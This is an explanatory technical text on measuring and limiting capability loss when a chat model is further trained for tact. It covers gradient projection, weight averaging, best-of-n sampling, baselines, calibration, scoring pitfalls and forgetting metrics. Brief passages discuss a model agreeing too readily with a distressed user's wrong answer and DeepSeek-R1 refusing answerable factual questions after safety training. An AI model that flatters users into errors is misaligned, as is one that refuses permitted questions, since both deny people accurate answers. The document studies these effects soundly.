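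The table compares projection with three other safeguards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. StrongReject tests refusals of harmful requests, SimpleQA tests recall of facts, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
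| After, with no safeguard | 99.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| LoRA | 99.9 | 0.1 | 61.2 | 16.8 |
| General data mixed in | 75.7 | 4.1 | 66.7 | 59.2 |
| Gradient projection | 94.5 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 57.7 |
| Weights averaged afterwards | 83.3 | 1.0 | 70.2 | 62.1 |

LoRA did much more damage here than training every weight. Mixing in general data erased more than half of the gain in refusals and still lowered the MMLU score. Projection kept most of the gain and recovered 60% of the loss on IFEval.

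Projection looks better in the paper's headline figures than in the individual scores. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, projection raises the "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7%, but this is an average of relative changes across ten tests, some with very low starting scores. About 86% of the improvement comes from SimpleQA, where the model scored 3.0% with projection and 0.5% without it. The MMLU score was lower with projection (70.6) than without it (72.1). Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

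Supervised fine-tuning took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 1 hour 49 minutes without it, and over 4 hours with general data mixed in. Projection mainly protects the skills the developer chooses. When Sun and colleagues protected only truthfulness, the SimpleQA score recovered but the IFEval score fell slightly. The company would therefore need to include chemistry questions in its reference examples. Sun and colleagues didn't test projection in reinforcement learning against a reward model, so the tact proposal would be a new use of the method.

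### Stopping early and averaging the weights

The company can also decide after training how much of the change to keep. The simplest way is to save copies of the model during the run and release an earlier one.

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues tested this and several other methods on OpenLLaMA-3B, which is now an old model. They first trained it to follow instructions, then trained it on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data by rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. They tested reading comprehension with SQuAD and DROP, translation from French to English, and common sense with several sets of multiple-choice questions.

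As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading and translation got steadily worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Stopping early therefore preserves some capability but gives up some reward, and the best time to stop depends on the skill. Stopping early also guards against over-optimization, and the only extra work is testing the saved copies of the model.

Averaging lets the run finish and then mixes the starting weights $\theta_0$ with the trained weights $\theta_1$:

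$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Lin and colleagues compared model averaging with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights or outputs, and a moving average of the weights during training. All of these methods reduced forgetting but lowered the reward somewhat, and model averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also clearly outperformed the KL penalty in their PPO runs.

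Simple geometry may partly explain why averaging helps. If the starting weights are about the best nearby for an old skill, the loss of that skill grows roughly with the square of the distance moved from them. Moving halfway back would then undo three-quarters of the loss. It would also give up at most half of the new reward, if each further step had brought less reward than the one before. But the same reasoning applies to any method that moves the model less, including early stopping, so it can't explain why averaging did better.

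Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the two models rely on different clues, and averaging pools them. In their simplified mathematical model, each network uses $n$ weak features, of which $n_o$ are common to both. If the two tasks are similar, the averaged network is as accurate as a single network with

$$\frac{2n^2}{n + n_o}$$

features. Two networks with ten features each and none in common would therefore perform like one with twenty. If all ten were the same, averaging would bring no benefit. It would also bring none if the two tasks had nothing to do with each other.

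This suggests averaging the early layers of a language model, which handle basic properties of words that are useful for almost any task. Lin and colleagues tested this by averaging about a third of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers at a time. Averaging only the first eight improved both the reward and the scores on old skills. The result fits their explanation, although the proof concerns a much simpler network.

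They then developed a layer-wise version that divides the network into three parts and gives each its own ratio, while keeping the average ratio fixed. It picks the ratios that make about 2,000 high-reward responses from the trained model most probable, so it needs no data on the old skills. The layer-wise version consistently gave a better trade-off than a single ratio. Using six or nine parts instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, so it worked slightly less well overall.

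Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$ for general use and say it reduces forgetting without reducing reward. In their formula, this value produces a mix of 80% starting weights and 20% new weights. It would be surprising if so small a share usually preserved all of the new behaviour. A company should check whether $\alpha$ applies to the starting weights or the new ones in its own software, and try several values, which requires no further training.

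The layer-wise version was also applied at this ratio to two open chat models with about 7 billion parameters. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compared each model's responses with GPT-4's own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
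| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most only slightly. The larger increase in win rate amounts to about ten of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The results also leave out the models' scores before preference tuning, so they don't show how much of the original capability loss the averaging reversed.

### Where averaging works less well

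Later results are less encouraging. Lu and colleagues tried three weight-merging methods on each of three models. Compared with ordinary DPO, merging changed the average benchmark score by between −1.2 and +0.6 points, and all three methods lowered the AlpacaEval score on both Qwen models. But there was little damage to repair, because ordinary DPO had left the average benchmark score unchanged on one model and raised it slightly on the other two.

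Merging a little at every training step worked better, with each update including a tiny part of what the model had learned in supervised fine-tuning. The better of the two versions raised the average benchmark score by 0.5 to 1.3 points over ordinary DPO and improved the chat ratings on all three models. The method requires more memory and a carefully chosen merging weight. On the smallest model, a weight of 0.0000005 gave the best average benchmark score (41.8), but at 0.0001 the score fell to 7.4.

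Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, concluded that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. They merged three specialized 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoints they had been trained from. Adding even a small share of the older weights made the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder perform worse and severely damaged the reasoning model OpenThinker3. An earlier OpenThinker model improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, which an average score can hide.

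The most likely reason for the disagreement is the distance between the models' weights. Averaging works only if weights between those of the two models still produce a working network, which becomes less likely as training moves the models apart. Lin and colleagues averaged the models from before and after a fairly short round of preference training, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder had gone through further pretraining on a very large body of code. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had drifted further apart than is usual in research on merging. The number of checkpoints can't be the main difference, because both teams merged only two, though Harmon and colleagues point out that other studies often merged eight or more.

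The two groups also made different comparisons. Lin and colleagues measured how much of its old skills a model keeps at a given level of reward. Harmon and colleagues mainly compared the merged model with the specialized one, so some of the forgetting they found may be the loss of new skills through merging.

Training for tact is closer to the case that Lin and colleagues studied because, like Sun and colleagues' safety training, it makes a modest change to a finished chat model. In Sun and colleagues' Llama model, averaging recovered 78% of the loss on IFEval and kept 62% of the gain on StrongReject. If tact training behaves similarly, averaging is well worth trying, but the company would likely lose some of the tact.

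### Leaving the weights alone

The company could also use best-of-$n$ sampling instead of training the chat model. The chat model generates $n$ responses, and the user sees the one that the tact model scores highest. The chat model keeps its capabilities because its weights don't change, but the answers users see can still get worse.

In the three-answer example, the model gives the reassuring wrong answer 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of four responses gives this answer is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, and the tact model chooses it whenever it appears. This lowers the student's chance of getting the correct answer from 60% to 21%. Training the model with $\beta = 0.5$ had almost the same effect.

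The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling comes from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so that an ordinary response is equally likely to have any rank $u$. The best of $n$ responses then has rank $u$ with probability density $n u^{n-1}$, and its KL divergence from an ordinary response is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

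The formula gives 0.64 nats for four responses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this is an upper bound. The true value is smaller when the model repeats responses, and it is 0.45 nats in the three-answer example. If the model always wrote the same response, choosing among four would change nothing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate, based on how likely the model was to write the chosen response.

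A divergence of 0.64 nats still allows accuracy to change by up to 56 percentage points, but a tighter limit applies because the system can return a wrong answer only if at least one of the $n$ responses is wrong. If the model answers a chemistry question wrongly 5% of the time, choosing among four responses can raise the error rate to at most $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%. This limit holds for every prompt, however bad the reward model is, a guarantee that none of the safeguards on training provides.

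A gentler version chooses among the $n$ responses at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. Here a larger $\beta$ gives the score $r$ more influence, the opposite of its effect in training. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that this method returns ordinary responses when $\beta$ is close to zero and approaches best-of-$n$ as $\beta$ grows. The company could therefore adjust the tact model's influence at any time by changing $\beta$.

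The main drawback is that writing four responses takes about four times as much computing as writing one, for as long as the product is in use. The company could avoid this by training the model on the chosen responses, but that is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the method that caused the losses in Lin and colleagues' main experiment. A safer way to reduce computing is to use the tact model only for messages that need it, such as those about bad news, and to return a single ordinary response to a plain chemistry question. The student with the failed synthesis needs both tact and chemistry, so the company should check the responses for correctness before the tact model chooses among them.

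## Choosing the tests and the baseline

These safeguards are worth using only if the tact training would do harm without them. To find out, the company has to compare the new model with a baseline, using tests that would detect harm if there were any. A poor choice of baseline or tests can mislead the company even when every score is accurate.

### What to compare the new model with

The obvious baseline is the checkpoint just before the tact training. Comparing it with the trained model shows how much the model changed during the run, which is what users will notice. It doesn't show that the tact reward caused the change, because the run also included new prompts and hundreds of updates, which could lower a chemistry score even without the tact reward.

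To isolate the effect of the tact reward, the company needs a control run that starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same prompts, settings and amount of computing, but leaves out the tact scores. If the tact reward was added to the old preference reward, the control run trains on the preference reward alone. If tact was the only reward, the company could randomly shuffle the tact scores among the responses to each prompt, so that the model would train similarly without learning anything about tact. The cold-style models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were a control of this kind.

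A comparison with the pretrained model shows the combined effect of all training since pretraining. The table uses invented scores for a model that gets 69% on a chemistry test after tact training.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 60% | +9 | What has all the later training done together? |
| Checkpoint just before tact training | 72% | −3 | How much did the model change during this run? |
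| Equal run without the tact reward | 71% | −2 | How much of the change did the tact reward cause? |

The company could truthfully report a nine-point gain over the pretrained model while its users lost three points. Training runs also differ by chance, so a two-point effect is convincing only if it persists when the company repeats both runs with different random seeds.

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 trained models with the checkpoints they came from. Reasoning training greatly improved performance in mathematics and logic when it started from a base model, but improved it little when it started from an instruction-tuned model and used a small dataset. The amount of data may explain some of the difference, but the researchers concluded that much of the gain over base models came from following instructions better.

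OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares the preference-tuned model with the pretrained model on 28 exams. The average score hardly changed, but 13 scores rose after tuning and 15 fell. The score on the multiple-choice part of the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam, which American high-school students take, rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. The AP microeconomics score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, but that exam had only 30 questions, so the difference was four answers.

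The score on the longest exam, which has 1,080 questions on medical knowledge, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, or about 35 fewer correct answers. That could be a real loss, but one drop of this size among 28 exams is weak evidence. OpenAI excluded written exam answers from the comparison because the tuned model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an advantage.

### A test for each ability

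Adding more tests doesn't necessarily cover more abilities. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that in four of them, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge rather than analysis. Across 23 tasks and ten models, a single factor explained 95% of the variation in scores, so most of the tasks ranked models by largely the same general ability. Training can still damage one skill without affecting the others, as Kumar and colleagues found when medical training ruined a model's counting. The company should therefore choose at least one test for each ability it wants to keep.

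Developers often use these six:

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose among four answers to questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history | Whether the model could give the answer without seeing it |
| SimpleQA | Give a short answer to an obscure factual question | Reasoning, explanation and everyday knowledge |
| GPQA | Choose among four answers to graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology | Whether an error comes from missing facts or faulty reasoning |
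| GSM8K | Solve a school mathematics problem that takes several steps | Advanced mathematics, and reasoning without numbers |
| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | Whether the response is correct or well written |
| TruthfulQA | Answer a question that invites a popular falsehood | Most other knowledge, and whether the model gives in to a user who insists |

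For recalled facts, SimpleQA is the stricter test because the model has to produce the answer itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that models can often answer popular multiple-choice tests from the options alone, without seeing the question. The paper proposes removing the options, letting the model write an answer, and having another language model check it against the correct one. This significantly changed the rankings of several models. The company could convert its own multiple-choice chemistry questions in the same way.

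GPQA is the closest of the six to the company's chemistry questions, but its hardest version, GPQA Diamond, has only 198 questions, so each is worth half a point. Sampling many responses to each question removes some of the noise but doesn't make up for the small number of questions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports averages over 64 responses per GPQA question, partly because taking only the model's most probable answer made scores vary widely between checkpoints.

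None of the six benchmarks covers programming, which training against a learned reward can also harm. When DeepSeek trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, is old enough for models to have seen the answers, and OpenAI found about 25% of it in GPT-4's pretraining data. The models before and after tact training would have seen the same answers, but HumanEval could still miss harm if the trained model recalls memorized solutions after losing some of its ability to write new ones. LiveCodeBench avoids much of this risk by collecting recent problems.

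Abilities can also move in opposite directions. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model. On a 2024 mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 39.2%, but on IFEval R1 scored 83.3% and V3 86.1%. GPT-4 improved greatly on TruthfulQA after preference tuning, although its base model had done only slightly better than GPT-3.5. Preference tuning had probably made GPT-4 less inclined to repeat popular sayings, which is useful but doesn't require knowing more facts. (OpenAI also didn't check whether TruthfulQA questions had got into its preference-tuning data.)

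None of these tests includes an upset student with a mistaken theory about a failed synthesis, the kind of case where tact training seems most likely to cause errors. The company will have to write those questions itself. Each chemistry question could have two versions, one plain and one from a distressed user who suggests a wrong answer. If accuracy falls only on the second version, the model probably still has the knowledge but agrees with the user too readily.

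### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\,\big|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. This expected calibration error is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. On part of MMLU, GPT-4's error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards, so the average gap grew from less than one percentage point to more than seven.

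A model can keep its accuracy but lose calibration, and then users can no longer tell its sound answers from its guesses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training damages calibration because developers don't usually measure it. It adds that preference-tuned models may shift their confidence to agree with the user, a particular risk for a model trained to be tactful.

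Findings differ on which training stage damages calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning damaged it significantly and that reinforcement learning from human feedback then made little difference. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version with added direct preference optimization, which was significantly miscalibrated.

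*Trained on Tokens* explains that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which a model minimizes by giving the true probabilities. Direct preference optimization doesn't use one, and neither would training against a tact model. Either of these last two stages can cause the damage, so a company that compared its tactful model only with the pretrained one could easily blame the wrong stage.

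For written answers, the company can sample perhaps twenty responses to each question, group those with the same meaning, and use the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. It should use the same prompt style before and after training, because *Trained on Tokens* found that even well-calibrated base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering.

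### Tests that are too easy

MMLU and GSM8K are too easy to show a modest loss in current leading models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 92.0% on GSM8K in 2023, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 90.8% on MMLU in January 2025. Even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 93.18% on GSM8K in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026). Leading models had also passed 90% on GPQA Diamond and IFEval by the end of 2025. SimpleQA was much harder. DeepSeek-R1 scored 30.1% and OpenAI's o1 scored 47.0% in early 2025, so SimpleQA is probably the most likely of these six tests to show a loss. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers.

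Damage is harder to detect with easy questions because the model has a wide margin on each one. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.5 on every question. Accuracy would fall two points, to 95%, on a test where the model had a 97% chance of getting each question right, but eleven points, to 59%, on a test where it had a 70% chance.

A company with a strong model should therefore look for questions that the model gets right only some of the time. An overall score of 70% doesn't guarantee that a test contains such questions, because the model might get the same 70% right every time. The company can find them by sampling several responses to each question.

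### Scores near chance

At the other extreme, a test can't reveal harm to a model that already scores no better than chance. Before preference tuning, GPT-4 scored 20.0% on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest with five options per question, which is the score expected from random guessing. It scored 32.0% afterwards, a gain of three answers on a 25-question exam, but no amount of damage to its mathematical ability could have caused a significant fall. Harmon and colleagues therefore report how much each model forgot alongside the most it could have forgotten, after correcting for guesses.

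Even when a model scores above chance, accuracy doesn't reflect a change from one wrong answer to another. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024), further fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on school science questions from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the two versions gave different answers to 32.8% of the questions. The model changed far more than its accuracy did, though it may have been guessing both times on some of those questions.

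### Answers in an unexpected format

A scoring program has to find the answer in the model's response, and training can change how the model presents it. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained for programming put their answers inside Python code. Others gave a number when the test expected the letter of an option. The scoring program can count such responses as forgetting even if the answer is correct.

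Verma measured how much test settings alone can change Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K. With a limit of 256 tokens per response, which cut off 59.2% of the responses, the model scored 51.55%. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 92.04%. Verma also scored one fixed set of responses with three different rules for finding the answer, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

Tact training could easily trigger errors like these. A model that begins with two sentences of encouragement may reach the token limit before the answer. The best of Verma's three rules took the last number in the response as the answer, so if a response ended with "take a break for 10 minutes", the rule would have recorded 10. One benchmark that Berriche and colleagues examined stopped each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so the benchmark recorded empty answers. Fixing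 this and related settings raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points.

The company should record how many responses reach the token limit and how many contain no answer the program can find. If either number rises after tact training, someone should read the failed responses before concluding that the model has forgotten chemistry. But a changed format still harms a customer whose software expects a single letter. The company should therefore fix the scoring for its chemistry test and use IFEval to measure failures to follow instructions.

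### Refusals

Most tests score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the lower score mainly to R1 refusing some questions after reinforcement learning for safety, and reported that R1 could score over 70% without this training. The safety training therefore lowered R1's score by more than six points, apparently with little or no loss of knowledge. On the English SimpleQA, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%.

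Counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately matters most when a developer adds a reward for caution. Suppose a model answers 64 of 100 questions correctly and 36 wrongly. After training, it answers 60 correctly and 15 wrongly and declines 25. Its accuracy has fallen by four points, but it is right on 80% of the questions it answers, up from 64%. A user may well prefer the new model, even though accuracy alone would make it look worse.

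The error can also go in the opposite direction. A model that says "I don't know" scores zero, while one that guesses with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. If a reward for confidence made the company's model guess instead of saying "I don't know", its score for recalled facts could rise without any new knowledge.

### Probabilities and written answers

Many evaluation programs score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of its response. They count the most probable letter as the model's choice and ignore its written answer. This suits a base model, which may not answer in a usable form, but a chat model often starts its response with something other than an answer letter.

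Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, scored four chat models on MMLU by first-token probability and by their written answers. Gemma-7B, which usually began its responses with the word "Answer", scored 30.2% by first-token probability and 50.8% by written answers, and the two methods gave different answers to 56.8% of the questions. Mistral-7B, which usually began with the answer's letter, scored 53.2% and 53.6%, and the methods differed on 10.2% of the questions. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scoring is especially unreliable when a question is likely to provoke a refusal.

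Newer models can show larger gaps between the two scoring methods, in either direction. Berriche and colleagues scored Gemma-4 at 86.6% by probability and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by written answers. These are extreme cases. The median gap among the eight affected models was 2.8 points, but even a gap that size could hide the loss the company is looking for or be mistaken for it.

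The test of whether performance has fallen should be the written answers, because they are what users see. The probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters can help explain why it fell. If the written answers get worse while the correct letter remains the most probable, the model has probably kept the knowledge. If both get worse, lost knowledge is more likely, although a new tendency to open with sympathy could also disturb the first-token probabilities. GPT-4's calibration figures also come from letter probabilities, so some of the apparent damage may not carry over to the confidence expressed in its written answers.

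### Facts that a plain question does not bring out

Training can also change how well a model retrieves what it knows. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families on factual questions. In one test, the models had to give the meanings of medical codes. When asked directly, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8%.

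R1 may not have learned more codes than V3. Reasoning models tended to work down the classification, for example from the chapter on urinary procedures to the codes beginning with 57, then to 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter. When Zhang and colleagues told the chat models to do the same, V3's score rose to 71.7%, while R1's barely changed, at 79.2%. V3 must already have learned many of the codes it missed when asked directly.

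The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-8B. They trained it on obscure facts that probably never appeared in its pretraining text, then tested it on different facts that are common in such text but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. It recalled 10.1% of these after reinforcement learning and 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data, so lucky guesses on a fourth attempt can't explain much of the gain. As in the experiments on forgetting by Chen and colleagues, most of the benefit came from training on responses newly generated by the current model.

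Tact training could have the opposite effect. If the tact model rewards short, soothing replies, the chat model may stop listing the intermediate facts that lead it to an answer. The company should therefore ask its chemistry questions both directly and with an instruction to recall related facts first. If the score falls only on the direct questions, the chat model still contains the facts, and changing its standing instructions may be enough to recover them.

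## Calculating how much was lost

Once the company has a fair baseline and reliable scoring, it has one list of right and wrong answers from before the tact training and another from after it. The usual next step is to subtract one average score from the other. Kim and colleagues measured forgetting this way in their study of preference data. If $c_k$ is a model's score on test $k$, the loss over $K$ tests is

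$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(c_k^{\text{before}} - c_k^{\text{after}}\big).$$

This number hides what happened to individual answers. Suppose the company's chemistry test has 2,000 questions with four options each. The chat model gets 1,600 right before training (80%) and 1,580 afterwards (79%). That looks like 20 forgotten answers, but a comparison question by question gives a different picture:

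| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 1,480 | 120 | 1,600 |
| Wrong before | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 1,580 | 420 | 2,000 |

The model lost 120 answers and gained 100, and the average shows only the difference.

Gains and losses often cancel out in this way. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tests. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so the score rose by 0.05 points. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy, which stores the same weights less precisely to save memory. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models had answered different questions correctly.

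Averaging over several tests hides even more of the loss. When Cho and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to classify the stance of a text, one of their settings lowered the average on the four unrelated tests by 3.0 points. The score on the worst-hit test fell by 19.6 points, and about 18% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

### Lost and gained answers

Harmon and colleagues therefore count losses and gains separately. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ questions, forgetting $F$ and backward transfer $BT$ are

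$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}.$$

In the example $F$ is 6% and $BT$ is 5%. Their difference always equals the fall in the average score, so a developer who reports both gives up nothing. Cho and colleagues report retention instead, the share of initially right answers that stay right, which here is 1,480 out of 1,600, or 92.5%. (Older research on continual learning often uses "backward transfer" for the net change in a task's score, so it is worth checking which definition a paper uses.)

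The argument for counting this way is that facts are not interchangeable. Harmon and colleagues point out that knowing one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. A customer who relied on one of the 120 lost answers gets no benefit from the 100 new ones.

### Correcting for guesses

Some of the 120 lost answers may have been lucky guesses. A model that guesses on a four-option test is right a quarter of the time, and a right guess before training followed by a wrong one afterwards looks exactly like forgetting.

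Harmon and colleagues correct for this with a simple model in which the language model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess. For each lucky guess there are $k-1$ failed ones, so with average accuracy $\bar a$, the share of lucky guesses is

$$x = \frac{1-\bar a}{k-1}.$$

At 80% accuracy with four options, the 20% of wrong answers imply another 6.7% of lucky ones, and the model really knew 73.3%. This last figure is also the most it could forget. To estimate how often a lucky guess turns into a wrong answer by chance, Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

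$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\big), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0).$$

The same reasoning in reverse gives the correction for gains, and it comes to the same number. In the example, $F_{\text{chance}}$ is 0.067 × 0.21, or 1.4%. Corrected forgetting is then 4.6% of the questions and corrected backward transfer is 3.6%. (The paper's own illustration has a slip. It describes a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, with raw forgetting of 10%, and gives about 6% after correction. The formula gives 8%.)

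The correction uses only two accuracies and the number of options, so it is easy to apply to published results. But it can be much too small. It is calculated as if a lucky guess had the same 21% chance of turning wrong as any other right answer, whereas a model that still doesn't know the answer and guesses again will be wrong 75% of the time.

Suppose that the tact training erased only 27 answers and taught the model no chemistry, and that the model makes a new guess each time it doesn't know an answer. Before training, it knows 1,467 answers and guesses at 533, getting 133 right and 400 wrong. When retested after training, it loses 100 of the 133 correct guesses and gets 100 of the 400 wrong ones right. It also gets about 20 of the 27 erased answers wrong. The totals are 120 lost and 100 gained, which exactly match the company's result. The formula gives 92 forgotten answers, although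 the model forgot only 27.

This is an extreme case, because real models often repeat the same mistake instead of guessing afresh each time. Models can also favour one option when they are unsure, so the company can check how often its model picks each letter. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) uses the same kind of correction to work out how far each benchmark score could fall, after first checking that yes and no answers were roughly balanced on a yes-or-no test.

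A better safeguard is to test the original model twice and count how many answers change without any training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, on two samples from the same model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found that between 1.3% and 2.8% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers switched between right and wrong when they reran it or changed the hardware or serving software. They had turned random sampling off, so the changes came from rounding errors. With sampling on, the company should expect more changes. If the original model loses 90 answers and gains 90 on a second attempt, most of the 120 and the 100 are noise.

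### Forgetting by stage, subject and size

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to their almost 30 trained models, using 12 public benchmarks. They divided the benchmarks into nearly 100 subjects and grouped those into nine areas. The models reasoned before choosing an option, except that base models answered MMLU without reasoning. The prompts for base models also included worked examples to show the format.

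The table gives the corrected totals for the 7-billion-parameter models, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen | 8.7 | 14.3 |
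| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| The same, on programming only | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Most of these models lost about 8% of the answers, regardless of training stage. The gains varied more and determined whether the average rose or fell. The two largest losses came from narrow training on mathematics and programming, though some of the programming model's losses were answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. At this model size, reasoning training on little data caused about as much forgetting as the other stages. Harmon and colleagues describe forgetting after such training as minimal, but the difference from other stages appeared only in larger models.

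The balance of gains and losses varied by subject. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 19.0% of the mathematics questions and lost 4.2%. In science and technology, which includes the chemistry questions, it gained 11.9% and lost 5.4%. In culture, it gained 5.2% and lost 16.5%, but that area contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

Larger models generally forgot less. Losses from instruction tuning fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion, and losses from reasoning training on little data fell from 7.7% at 7 billion to 3.9% at 32 billion. The paper reports the same trend for further pretraining on code, but the totals there rose from 6.8% to 7.6% and then 8.0% as the models grew, and fell only at the largest size, to 6.4%.

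INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, is the closest match to the tact proposal because its developers applied reinforcement learning to an already post-trained model. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training barely changed the model, since it brought negligible gains even in the mathematics it targeted. If so, the result is weak evidence about a run that does change behaviour. It is more useful as a rough indication of how much noise remains after the correction, because the models generated their answers by random sampling.

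### Comparing answers to the same questions

The company measured the one-point fall on one set of 2,000 questions, and another set of the same kind would have given a different figure. If the company treats the two scores as coming from separate exams, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is 1.28 points. The 90% confidence interval then runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1.

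This overstates the uncertainty because both versions of the model answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead. That difference is −1 for a lost answer, +1 for a gained one and 0 otherwise, so the standard error of its average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{F + BT - (F - BT)^2}{N}}.$$

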